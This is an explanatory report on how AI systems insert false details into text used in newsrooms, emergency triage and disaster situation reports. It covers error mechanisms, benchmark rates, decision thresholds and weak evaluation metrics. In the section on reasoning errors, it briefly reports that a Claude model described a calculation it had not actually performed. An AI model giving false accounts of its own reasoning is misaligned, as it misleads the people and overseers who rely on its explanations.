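# Hallucination Risks in AI Content for Journalism, Medical Triage and Disaster Response

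## What hallucination means and where AI text is used in news, triage and disasters

A hallucination is AI output presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the evidence the model was given. Many hallucinations are small. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give three examples in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, a study of how to repair such mistakes: a picture of two trucks is captioned as showing three, an intact bridge is described as collapsed, and "light rain" in a recording becomes a "heavy storm". They list journalism, medical triage (the sorting of patients by urgency) and disaster response among the uses of the models that make these mistakes. People in these fields act on the text, and may do so without seeing the picture or hearing the recording.

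The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, the term also came to cover false statements.

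### How a model writes

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Given "After the flood, the bridge was", the model might assign a probability of 40% to "closed", 25% to "damaged" and 5% to "open". It then has to continue the sentence from whichever word it picked.

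*MultiToP* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about video, writes the step as a formula:

y_t ~ p(y_t | v, x, y_<t)

The model draws the next token, y_t, from a probability distribution that depends on the video v, the user's question x and everything it has already written, y_<t. The formula has no term for truth, so the model produces a true word only if the video, the question and its training have made that word probable. A hallucination occurs when the model assigns probability to words that conflict with the video and then produces them.

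Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) is evidence that a model can plan ahead even though it writes one word at a time. Researchers looked inside a Claude model as it completed a rhyming couplet and found candidate rhymes for "grab it" already active before the second line began. When they suppressed the internal representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination to how developers train and grade models. They consider word-by-word output statistically no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

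A multimodal model takes in images, audio or video as well as text. Most have a separate encoder that turns a picture or a recording into a series of numerical vectors, and a connector that converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) examines two newer models that have no separate encoder. One of them, Google's Gemma-4 12B, cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and sound into slices of 40 milliseconds, and converts each into a token with a single linear transformation. The first dozen of its 48 layers then do the work of an encoder. In both designs, an image becomes a series of extra items in the same sequence as the words.

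*HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in artificial environments where the true state of things is always known. The leading models were close to perfect on what they had directly observed, but they still made mistakes in recalling earlier observations and predicting what would happen next. The models also relied on testimony in the environment over direct observation, which is a weakness in a system that has to combine a photograph of a road with forty posts about it.

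### Faithful is not the same as factual

Researchers with different specialties can disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that is shown the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

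The first researcher is judging faithfulness, which is agreement between an output and its input, even if the input is false. The second is judging factuality, which is agreement between the output and the real world. An output can be faithful, factual, both or neither.

Suppose an article correctly reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that repeats this is faithful to the article and factual. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the agency rejected the vaccine, which is both unfaithful to the article and false.

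An unfaithful statement can still be true. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes a news story that mentioned only a "Mr Juncker". A model's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct but did not appear in the story. The researchers labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART, a leading summarisation model of the time. About 15.5% of the items were correct additions, and another 14.8% were additions that were wrong or that the labellers could not confirm. Correct additions can help a reader, as Cao and colleagues argue. But the source stories supported them no better than the wrong ones, and details such as titles can go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, so the same phrase in a summary of a 2021 story would have been a mistake.

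The most confusing case is text that is faithful to its source but false. Suppose a resident posts that the bridge on the county road has collapsed, when it was actually a different bridge. A model that condenses the day's posts writes "The county road bridge has collapsed." The model has invented nothing and its summary matches the post, so catching the error requires looking at the bridge or finding a second account of it. If the model had written "a resident reports that the bridge has collapsed", the sentence would have been both faithful and true, so it matters a good deal whether the model keeps the attribution. Liu and colleagues make a related point about testing, which is that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims and an evaluator should not merge them.

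To clear up the confusion over terms, they propose making three choices explicit before anyone counts errors: what counts as true (the "reference world"), what part of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then splits the output into claims, the smallest statements that a person can check separately, and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Under this scheme, the bridge sentence is a hallucination if the reference is the actual road, but not if it is the resident's post.

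The scheme does not count claims marked unknown as hallucinations, which seems too lenient for journalism, medical triage and disaster response. A death toll that nobody can trace to a source is a problem for an editor even if it later proves right. The wider definition, which covers unsupported claims as well as false ones, suits this work better.

### Local errors and their neighbours

A local factual error is one wrong detail, such as a number, place, name or negation, in an output that is otherwise correct. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which an article gives a company's revenue as $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected. The summary has the right revenue figure but reports that the company "exceeded" expectations.

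How much such an error counts in a test depends on the rules. Liu and colleagues label a whole output as hallucinated if it contains one false claim. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, instructs its annotators to label some partly inaccurate answers "no hallucination" and to write out the faulty passage separately. The same text could therefore be counted as a hallucination in only one of two studies, so a hallucination rate means little unless one knows which rule produced it. Other schemes extend the term beyond false claims. *HAD* (2025) has eleven categories of hallucination, one of which covers answers of the wrong length or tone. Those are failures to follow instructions and are unlikely to cause harm such as sending an ambulance to the wrong address.

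An omission is harder to find than a wrong claim. A triage note may give the patient's age, complaint and blood pressure correctly but leave out that the patient takes blood thinners. Cossio classes the omission of crucial details as a form of hallucination, but it is useful in practice to separate omissions from wrong claims, because checking the note claim by claim will not reveal what was left out. The checker has to start from the evidence and look for what is missing from the note.

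Misattribution means crediting a statement to the wrong source, as when a police estimate of the number of injured is attributed to the hospital. Even if the number is correct, readers will give it the wrong weight, and a reporter who wants to confirm it will call the wrong people.

In a reasoning error, the facts are right but the conclusion does not follow from them. A triage tool might correctly record a racing pulse and a high fever, then rate the patient as routine. Liu and colleagues likewise separate hallucination from planning errors, which a system can make even when its picture of the world is correct. The distinction is not always clear. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a cosine it could not easily compute, it sometimes gave a false account of its own reasoning, describing a calculation of which they could find no internal trace.

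Hallucination differs from deliberate fakery in that it doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive. If someone doctors a photograph to show a fallen bridge and a model describes the photograph accurately, the person is lying, but the model's output is faithful to a false input. In January 2026 a wind forecast map from the US National Weather Service showed two nonexistent places in Idaho, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod", as Mellen reported in *'Whata Bod'* (2026). A local office had used AI to draw the base map, and staff had evidently not noticed the names.

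### Where people use the text

People who use chatbots for news ask for the latest headlines, summaries and, most commonly, answers to follow-up questions, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Newsrooms use AI to transcribe, translate and copy-edit, and some now let it draft articles. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes an "AI rewrite desk" at Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer that turns reporters' notes into articles. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the US outlet RuntimeWire went from a conference transcript to a published story in about six minutes.

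In medicine, members of the public describe their symptoms to a chatbot, which advises them whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait. Other tools help emergency department staff by summarising records, drafting notes from conversations with patients, or suggesting an urgency level to the triage nurse.

In disaster response, AI text is typically used for situation reports, which are short summaries of what is known about an emergency, written for the people who direct the response. Zhao and colleagues tested their repair method on this task with CrisisFACTS, a collection of noisy text streams and images from five disasters. A second use is public warnings and forecasts, though the National Weather Service told Mellen that AI is uncommon in its public material but not prohibited.

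### From evidence to action

In all of these uses, a model drafts text from evidence, and a person reads the draft and acts on it. A wrong detail introduced in the draft causes harm only if the reader misses it, so it matters a great deal who the reader is and whether they can consult the evidence.

| Use | Evidence | Reader | Action | Can the reader see the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News chatbot | Published articles | Member of the public | Believes, shares, votes | Often, by following a link |
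| Newsroom draft | Notes, transcripts, documents | Editor, then the public | Publishes; believes | The editor can; the public mostly cannot |
| Symptom chatbot | The user's own account | The patient | Seeks care or waits | Knows the symptoms, not the medicine |
| Emergency department tool | Patient, records, measurements | Nurse or doctor | Sets the order of treatment | Yes, while the patient is there |
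| Situation report | Posts, photographs, field messages | Emergency manager | Sends crews and supplies | In principle; rarely in the time available |
| Public warning | Forecasts and maps | Residents | Leave, shelter or stay | Very little of it |

Many people who use chatbots for news don't regularly check the sources available to them. In the Reuters Institute's survey, fewer than half of these users say they always or often click through to the source, and the true share may be lower because people may overstate how often they check.

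Checking AI text is also much harder for some readers than for others. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a newsroom where AI contributes to more than 200 stories a day and a human checks every one. Its subtitle is "The check is cheap for whoever did the work." The Cleveland procedure fits that principle because an editor reviews the AI draft and then returns it to the reporter who gathered the notes (Business Report, 2026). That reporter was in the room and can spot a wrong name from memory, while a subscriber reading the finished story has no notes to compare it with.

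In triage, too, some people can check the text more easily than others. The nurse at the desk can check a note by asking the patient again. A doctor who opens the same note two hours later, when the patient is asleep or on another ward, has mainly the note to rely on. The user of a symptom chatbot knows better than anyone whether the pain is on the left or the right, but may be unable to tell whether the chatbot's advice is sound.

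The distance between the reader and the facts is greatest in a disaster. An emergency manager may be an hour's drive from the bridge, relying on a one-page report drawn from several hundred posts while a crew waits for a route. Sometimes the public can spot an error more easily than an official can. Anyone who lives on Camas Prairie could have told the Weather Service that there is no town called Whata Bod, but a driver passing through could not.

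## How models insert wrong details into mostly correct text

A language model would make factual mistakes even if every document it learned from were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this for base models, which have completed only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions.

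### Errors from error-free data

The proof has to show that a good model of the language will also produce errors. This is not trivial, because some programs never make mistakes, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that only recites documents from an error-free collection. Neither is a good model of the language, though, because a good model has to assign sensible probabilities to sentences it has never seen.

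It does so by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. A language model can sort this pile. One looks up the probability it assigns to each statement and calls the statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. A model that sorts badly is assigning too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones, and this puts a lower limit on the share of its own output that is wrong:

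err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own text that fall above the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if there were a gap, slightly scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's training score.

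For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern lets a model work out a birthday from a name. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can only guess.

Kalai and his co-authors use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are in this position. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 logged sightings are of species that appear only once in the log, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts δ and some small corrections, which come to about one percentage point for a billion training examples.

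Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in their training data. They are more likely to make mistakes about a birthday that appears only in an obituary. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Models are presumably also more likely to get wrong the first name of a county fire chief or the name of the only clinic in a valley, and local news and emergencies involve many such facts.

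The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program could avoid it by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replying "I don't know". Later training could also teach a model to admit ignorance, but according to the paper, models often fail to do so because of how common tests are scored.

Some mistakes don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. Models typically receive such a word as a few tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out and reliably gives the correct answer of one. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but no model can work out a birthday that was missing from its training text.

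### When expectation outweighs the evidence

A model can also have the right fact available and fail to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions to test for this. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. In the paper's example, the two people are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the added fact is that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The correct answer is Fermi, but a model may still choose Einstein because his name appears so often with relativity in its training text.

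The researchers also asked the models about each relevant fact separately. Many of the wrong choices came from models that had answered those questions correctly, so lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the errors. The example depends on the word "not", which is worrying for an editor or a nurse because statements such as "Police have not named a suspect" and "the patient does not take blood thinners" depend on it too.

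Hu and his co-authors also offer a theorem, though it is weaker evidence than their experiments. According to the theorem, the odds of the wrong answer grow with how often its association appeared in training. To derive it, they assume that the prompt does not shift the model's preference between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They see this assumption as describing cases where the two candidates rarely appeared together in training.

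Zhao and colleagues found a similar tendency in descriptions of photographs. They showed a picture of a person wakeboarding, with no boat visible, to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model that takes text, images, sound and video. The model wrote that the tow rope was attached to a boat when they asked for a free description, but that it was connected to an unseen source when they asked for a list of separate facts. A boat may well have been outside the frame, but some parks tow wakeboarders by cable, and the picture doesn't show which was used.

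They then repeated the comparison on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection with labels for the objects in each picture. They chose nine pairs of things that often appear together:

- beach and umbrella
- bed and person
- dining table and cup
- grass and dog
- kitchen and knife
- road and car
- sky and airplane
- snow and skis
- water and boat

Every photograph contained the first item of a pair but not the second. The researchers counted how often the model mentioned the missing item anyway. The model did so more often in free descriptions for every pair. Asking for separate facts instead lowered the rate by a factor of about 2.6.

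Zhao and his co-authors think the likely cause is that the model's own earlier words influence what it writes next. Once "tow rope" is in the text, "boat" is a probable continuation whatever the picture shows, and after "boat" a driver becomes more probable too. In a list of short facts, each item has less of a story to continue. It's not clear that this accounts for the whole difference, though. The paper's prompt for extracting facts from images also contains an instruction to include only what the model can verify. If the probe used the same wording, some of the improvement may come from that instruction. The researchers then used this result as the basis for a method of repairing drafts.

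Sometimes the user's question introduces the wrong detail. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question in French about what the black sheep in a photograph is doing. The model MiniCPM-V 4.5 replied that the sheep was grazing on the green lawn, and cited its lowered head as evidence. All three people who checked the answer marked the words "black sheep" as an invention, so the model had described the posture of an animal that they did not find in the picture. Similarly, an emergency manager who asks how many people are stranded on a collapsed bridge could receive an answer that treats the bridge as collapsed when it is still standing.

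### Errors in describing images

Mickus and his co-authors sort the errors that models make about images into four main types: inventing something, misdescribing something that is there, misreading visible text, and miscounting. Their annotators checked 18,400 outputs from five models and marked the exact words that were wrong. Although the researchers drew on material designed to provoke hallucinations, most annotations marked no error, and only about 3.5% marked five or more. Faulty answers usually had one or a few wrong passages.

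The way models process images probably contributes to these errors. In a model that divides an image into squares, a distant truck or road sign may occupy only one or two of them. That leaves little visual evidence to counter the patterns the model learned in training about what a road usually contains.

The best-known measure of image errors is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It covers only objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not contain, and it has two forms:

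CHAIR_i = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = sentences that mention an absent object ÷ all sentences

Suppose a photograph shows two people, a truck, a car and a dog, and a model writes: "Two people stand beside a truck. A dog sits on the roof of a car. A boat floats behind them." The caption mentions five kinds of object, but the boat is not in the photograph, so CHAIR_i is 1/5, or 20%. One of the three sentences contains the error, so CHAIR_s is 1/3, or about 33%. An evaluator who treated the whole caption as one unit would record an error rate of 100%.

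A model could have a perfect CHAIR score and still make the mistakes that matter most to a rescue crew. CHAIR would not catch a caption that turned two trucks into three, because it checks only whether trucks are present. It would also miss an intact bridge described as collapsed, because it does not check the condition of objects. The COCO labels it usually relies on also cover only 80 kinds of object, which do not include bridges.

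### Errors in speech, sound and video

A summary of recorded speech can contain errors from the transcript, which a separate system often produces. Many transcription systems choose each word based partly on the sound and partly on the words they have already written. During a pause, or when wind or a siren drowns out the speaker, the earlier words have more influence, and the system may write a fluent phrase that nobody said. It can also drop a short word, so that "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain". A faithful summary of that transcript will repeat the mistake, and only someone who checks the recording will find it.

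Errors in describing other sounds are hard to measure. Zhao and his co-authors had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B describe clips from Clotho, a collection of everyday recordings, and compared the sounds it mentioned with the ten that a separate audio-tagging program rated most likely. About 80% of the mentions had no match. Some of these may still be correct, because the tagging program can be wrong or use a different name for the same sound.

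A model that processes video as a sample of still frames can miss something that happens between them or get the order of events wrong. The VideoHallucer benchmark uses pairs of yes-or-no questions, one about something in the video and one about something invented. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered yes to 1.5% of the questions about invented items, but this low rate may only reflect a tendency to avoid answering yes. It got 21% of the ordinary questions right, and both questions in a pair right 17% of the time. The paper also gives an accuracy of 49.5% on the invented items, which is hard to reconcile with so few wrong yes answers unless many replies counted as neither yes nor no.

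### Medical images

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* that a fluent report on a medical scan can mix phrases that the scan supports with phrases that it does not. A doctor cannot tell from a score for the whole report which phrases to distrust. Reassuring statements can also be wrong, because "no focal consolidation", meaning no dense patch in the lung, is as much a claim about the image as a statement that there is a tumour. Asking the model again is not a reliable check, because it can repeat the same unsupported phrase each time. Their definition of hallucination excludes omissions, so a report that fails to mention a fracture could still count as free of hallucination.

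AI can also add false details to a scan before anyone describes it. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) explains that some systems reconstruct a full image from a fast MRI or low-dose CT scan. These scans collect less data than usual, and the system fills the gaps with patterns it has learned from other patients. The resulting image can show anatomy the patient doesn't have or hide a disease the patient has.

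Their review also claims that general-purpose models hallucinate less than models trained specifically for medicine, which could affect which systems hospitals buy. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) is the source of these figures and tested seven general-purpose models and four medical ones. The reported test statistic implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings between the two groups. The review gives two different p-values for the gap, 0.012 and below 0.001. Only 0.012 can be right, because the smallest p-value this test can produce with seven models against four is about 0.006.

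However, the figures come from Med-HALT, a benchmark of text tasks rather than medical imaging. In some tasks, the model must recognise a nonsensical medical question or notice that none of the offered answers is correct. In others, it must recall the title or web address of a research paper. Alshahrani and Behzad acknowledge that the benchmark mostly tests language, and that specialised systems may do better at reconstructing scans.

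The two groups differ in more than medical training. The medical models that Kim and his co-authors describe include PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca-13B, which are adapted from small open models, while the general-purpose group includes much newer commercial models from OpenAI and Google. Alshahrani and Behzad suggest that narrow medical training makes models rigid, but showing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training. The medians do show that medical models are not necessarily more reliable. *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark of 10,000 medical questions with hallucinated answers, supports this conclusion. General-purpose models could outperform medical ones at detecting the false answers when given the relevant knowledge. Models had particular trouble with false answers that were close to the truth.

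Kim and his co-authors also had doctors examine the errors that remained. Between 64% and 72% came from faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge, which fits what Hu and his co-authors found with their scientists. Prompting models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. The abstract of the imaging review misstates this as "up to 86.4% hallucination reduction", a much stronger claim.

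### Rates for recent models

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from about 3% to nearly 60%, depending mostly on the task. The table adds results from *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues), which tests leading models on long medical conversations and dense case reports.

| Task | Error rate | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Describing COCO photographs (CHAIR_s) | GPT-5.5: 12%; Claude Haiku 4.5: 8%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 3% | Counts, conditions, visible text, most kinds of object |
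| Choosing between two similar scientists | 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model set-ups | Free writing; use of web search |
| Choosing an action under an everyday constraint | DeepSeek: 36.4%; Claude: 16.2%; GPT: 8.8%; Gemini: 3.6% | Free writing; use of web search |
| Med-HALT medical questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 12.4%, or under 3% with step-by-step reasoning | Images; conversations with patients |
| Medical conversations and case reports | 29.1% to 59.0% across leading models | Scans and recordings |

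The everyday questions also come from Hu and his co-authors. In their example, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there to be washed.

A lower CHAIR score on photographs doesn't necessarily mean that a model identifies objects better. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older and smaller open model, scored 6% in the same study, half the rate of GPT-5.5. A model that names only the most obvious objects will have a low score, because a detailed caption has more chances to be wrong. A low score is therefore useful only if the caption also contains what the reader needs.

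The two medical rows differ even more. The Med-HALT result suggests that a good model would be wrong about one time in eight, or less often if it reasons first. On long conversations and dense case reports, which are closer to the work of an emergency department, even the best model Lu et al. tested hallucinated 29.1% of the time. The two tests use different models and count errors differently, so the gap does not reflect difficulty alone. Still, the higher figures seem the safer guide for choosing a triage tool.

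These numbers also become outdated quickly, and newer models have already replaced several of those in the table. Mickus and his co-authors note that benchmarks made from the mistakes of particular models lose their value as those models fall out of use, so they tried having people write the hallucinations instead. When they asked ten models to spot the errors, those that did well on the human-written examples also tended to do well on machine-written ones, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.92. Human-written errors are therefore a reasonable way to test error detectors, but they don't measure how often a new model will make such errors itself.

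## How one wrong detail changes a decision

A model can get 99% of its claims right and still be risky to rely on, because only a few of the claims in a report determine what the reader does. In a hypothetical flood, a river rises overnight and a model drafts a one-page situation report covering rainfall, road closures, shelters, power cuts and a bridge to a campsite on the far bank. The report is correct except that it describes the bridge as collapsed, although the photograph given to the model shows water just below an intact deck.

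The emergency manager sends a team to search the water below the bridge and reroutes an ambulance bound for the far bank, adding 40 minutes to its trip. If the model had instead got the rainfall wrong by two millimetres, the manager would have made the same decisions as with the correct figure, but an average error rate counts the two mistakes equally.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose the report makes 40 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. These numbers, like all those about the flood, are illustrative. The chance that all 40 claims are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about 33% of such reports would contain at least one error.

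If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, each claim has a 0.2% chance of containing an error that gets through, and a 40-claim report has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.998^40) of containing at least one. An agency that issued twelve reports a day would still send out nearly one faulty report a day on average. The 80% is an assumption too, and a reviewer who could not see the photograph would probably do worse.

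Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because models get rare facts wrong more often and emergencies involve many rare facts. Suppose 36 routine claims each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong, while the four that the manager will act on each have a 5.5% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of those four is wrong is about 20%, compared with about 4% if errors were spread evenly.

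The calculation changes again if one error makes others more likely, as Zhao and colleagues suspect it does. After wrongly writing that the bridge has collapsed, a model might add that the road is impassable, the campsite is cut off and a car is in the river. If details came in groups of four that were either all right or all wrong, and each group had a 1% chance of being wrong, only about 10% of reports would contain an error. Those reports would have about four errors each, so the average number of errors per report would stay the same.

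Therefore, when errors are correlated, fewer reports are faulty, but each faulty report is worse. Four false statements that fit together can seem to confirm each other. A reviewer who accepts the collapse has little reason to doubt that the campsite is cut off, though one who catches any of the errors may go back and find the rest. The same problem can arise between organisations. If a newsroom and a rescue service give the same photograph to the same model, their matching reports are not independent.

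### The threshold for acting

Whether an error changes a decision depends on how close the decision was. Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_over the cost of a needless escalation and C_under the cost of a missed emergency. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, because it is wasted only if there is no emergency. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_under. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

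p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit the medical version of this rule to Pauker and Kassirer in *The threshold model revisited*, and write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. The threshold depends on how people value the outcomes, so a patient who fears a treatment's side effects more than the disease will have a higher one. It also varies with the disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain a patient has lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

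If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation (an illustrative ratio), the manager should escalate when the chance of an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 3% chance that someone has driven back to the campsite and needs rescue. That is high enough to send a boat. Then the manager reads in the report that the bridge fell during the night. This is alarming, but it also means fewer people could have crossed to the campsite, so the manager lowers the estimate to 1% and keeps the boat for other work. But the bridge is still standing, and the estimate should still be 3%.

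This reversal doesn't require strong evidence. A detail can lower the probability from 3% to 1% if it is only about three times as likely to appear when nobody needs rescue as when somebody does.

Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, calculated a risk threshold of 2.0% for testing emergency patients for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. They estimated each patient's risk from earlier patients who matched on all of eight details. Two of the most common profiles differed only in age, and the estimated risk was 5% for women over 50 and 1% for women aged 39 to 50. A note that gave a 52-year-old woman's age as 42 could therefore move her below the threshold for further tests.

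Weather services often set higher thresholds. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) uses a lowest cut-off of 10% in its example of a rain warning for Sydney, which would suit a service that considers a missed event nine times as bad as a false alarm. The paper also shows that a system can miss a danger by checking each level of severity separately. If moderate, severe and extreme rain each have a 9% chance, such a system issues no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%.

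The manager could also look for more evidence before deciding. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) treats the closing of a damaged bridge as a series of choices. Keeping the bridge open for another period exposes traffic to the risk of collapse but also provides new sensor data, and the method recalculates the threshold as the data and costs change. In the flood, the manager could send a drone to the campsite. A false detail can prevent this too, because a manager who thinks the risk is only 1% may not consider the flight worthwhile.

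### The details that decisions depend on

Six kinds of detail are especially likely to change a decision. The examples in the table are invented.

| Detail | News | Medical triage | Disaster response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Two deaths become 12 | A temperature of 39.7°C becomes 37.9°C | 40 stranded people become 14 |
| Place | The story names the wrong town | Chest pain becomes stomach pain | River Road becomes River Lane |
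| Time | An old resignation becomes today's news | Weakness that began an hour ago becomes yesterday's | High water at 3 a.m. becomes 3 p.m. |
| Identity | A suspect's brother becomes the suspect | The note lists another patient's allergy | The report lists the wrong care home as evacuated |
| Negation | "Have not ruled out arson" becomes "have ruled out arson" | "Chest pain" becomes "no chest pain" | An intact bridge becomes a collapsed one |
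| Attribution | A campaign group's estimate becomes a police figure | The patient's guess becomes a doctor's diagnosis | A resident's post becomes a fire service report |

In some medical rules, an error in almost any detail can change the decision. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a trial protocol, describes a checklist that lets doctors skip tests for a blood clot in the lung if a low-risk patient meets all eight conditions. Three conditions set limits on age, pulse and blood oxygen. The other five require that something be absent, such as recent surgery or coughing up blood. If a summary changed a patient's "recent surgery" to "no recent surgery", the patient could appear to meet every condition despite needing tests.

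Researchers have found several of these errors in real model output. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* gives an example in which the model reported a negative HINTS result as positive. HINTS is an eye-movement examination that helps doctors recognise strokes in dizzy patients. In two other cases, the model presented an interim plan as the final one, which is an error of time. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on stroke procedures, in which about 45% of hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body.

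*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* describes a stroke case in which the system identified the relevant details but made the wrong recommendation because it also invented content.

### Why text-quality scores hardly register them

Developers often grade a model's text by comparing it with a reference text written by a person. Older scores such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that the two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then measures how closely the words in one text match those in the other. If a 400-word flood report differed from its reference only in saying "collapsed" instead of "intact", a simple count of matching words would give it 99.75%.

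In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on chest CT reports. They had a language model insert errors, mainly wrong sides of the body and wrong negations. BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even when a report contained several errors. When the language model was told to reword reports but keep the medical content, BERTScore and the word-overlap scores fell by 1% to 49%. GREEN, a score that uses a trained model to count clinical errors, did better, falling by 0.08 after one inserted error and 0.61 after several. The researchers did not independently check the inserted errors, so these figures are approximate.

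BERTScore can rate a wrong text as highly as a correct one. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write conclusions from sets of medical studies, and in one condition it gave them negated evidence. Conclusions by OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.835 with the correct studies and 0.840 with the negated ones, a difference within the margin of error. *FinNuE* (2025) also found problems when it used BERTScore to rank financial statements by how far their figures had changed.

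Swapped names are a problem in translation. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, swapped names in reference translations and checked whether the scores for a machine translation fell, as they should. Even the two most robust metrics gave a higher score with the wrong names in about a quarter of passages. The results for older metrics are harder to interpret. One that counts shared characters rose by 43 points on average, which seems like more than a few changed names could explain.

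Automatic scores can also favour text that doctors rate as less safe. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, compared AI notes with doctors' notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. On a version of ROUGE that counts shared word pairs, the AI notes scored 0.322 and the doctors' notes 0.088. Three doctors reviewed 50 pairs and rated the AI notes less safe, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 4.50 for the doctors' notes. The ROUGE comparison favoured the AI notes because the reference notes came from the same edited collection the researchers had used to train the model.

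### Harmless errors and human errors

Most wrong details may do no harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Hartman and colleagues found few hallucinations, all of which posed mild or no risk, but about 7% of the doctors' ratings put faulty logic in the AI notes at the second most serious level of risk. Both studies used models that are now old.

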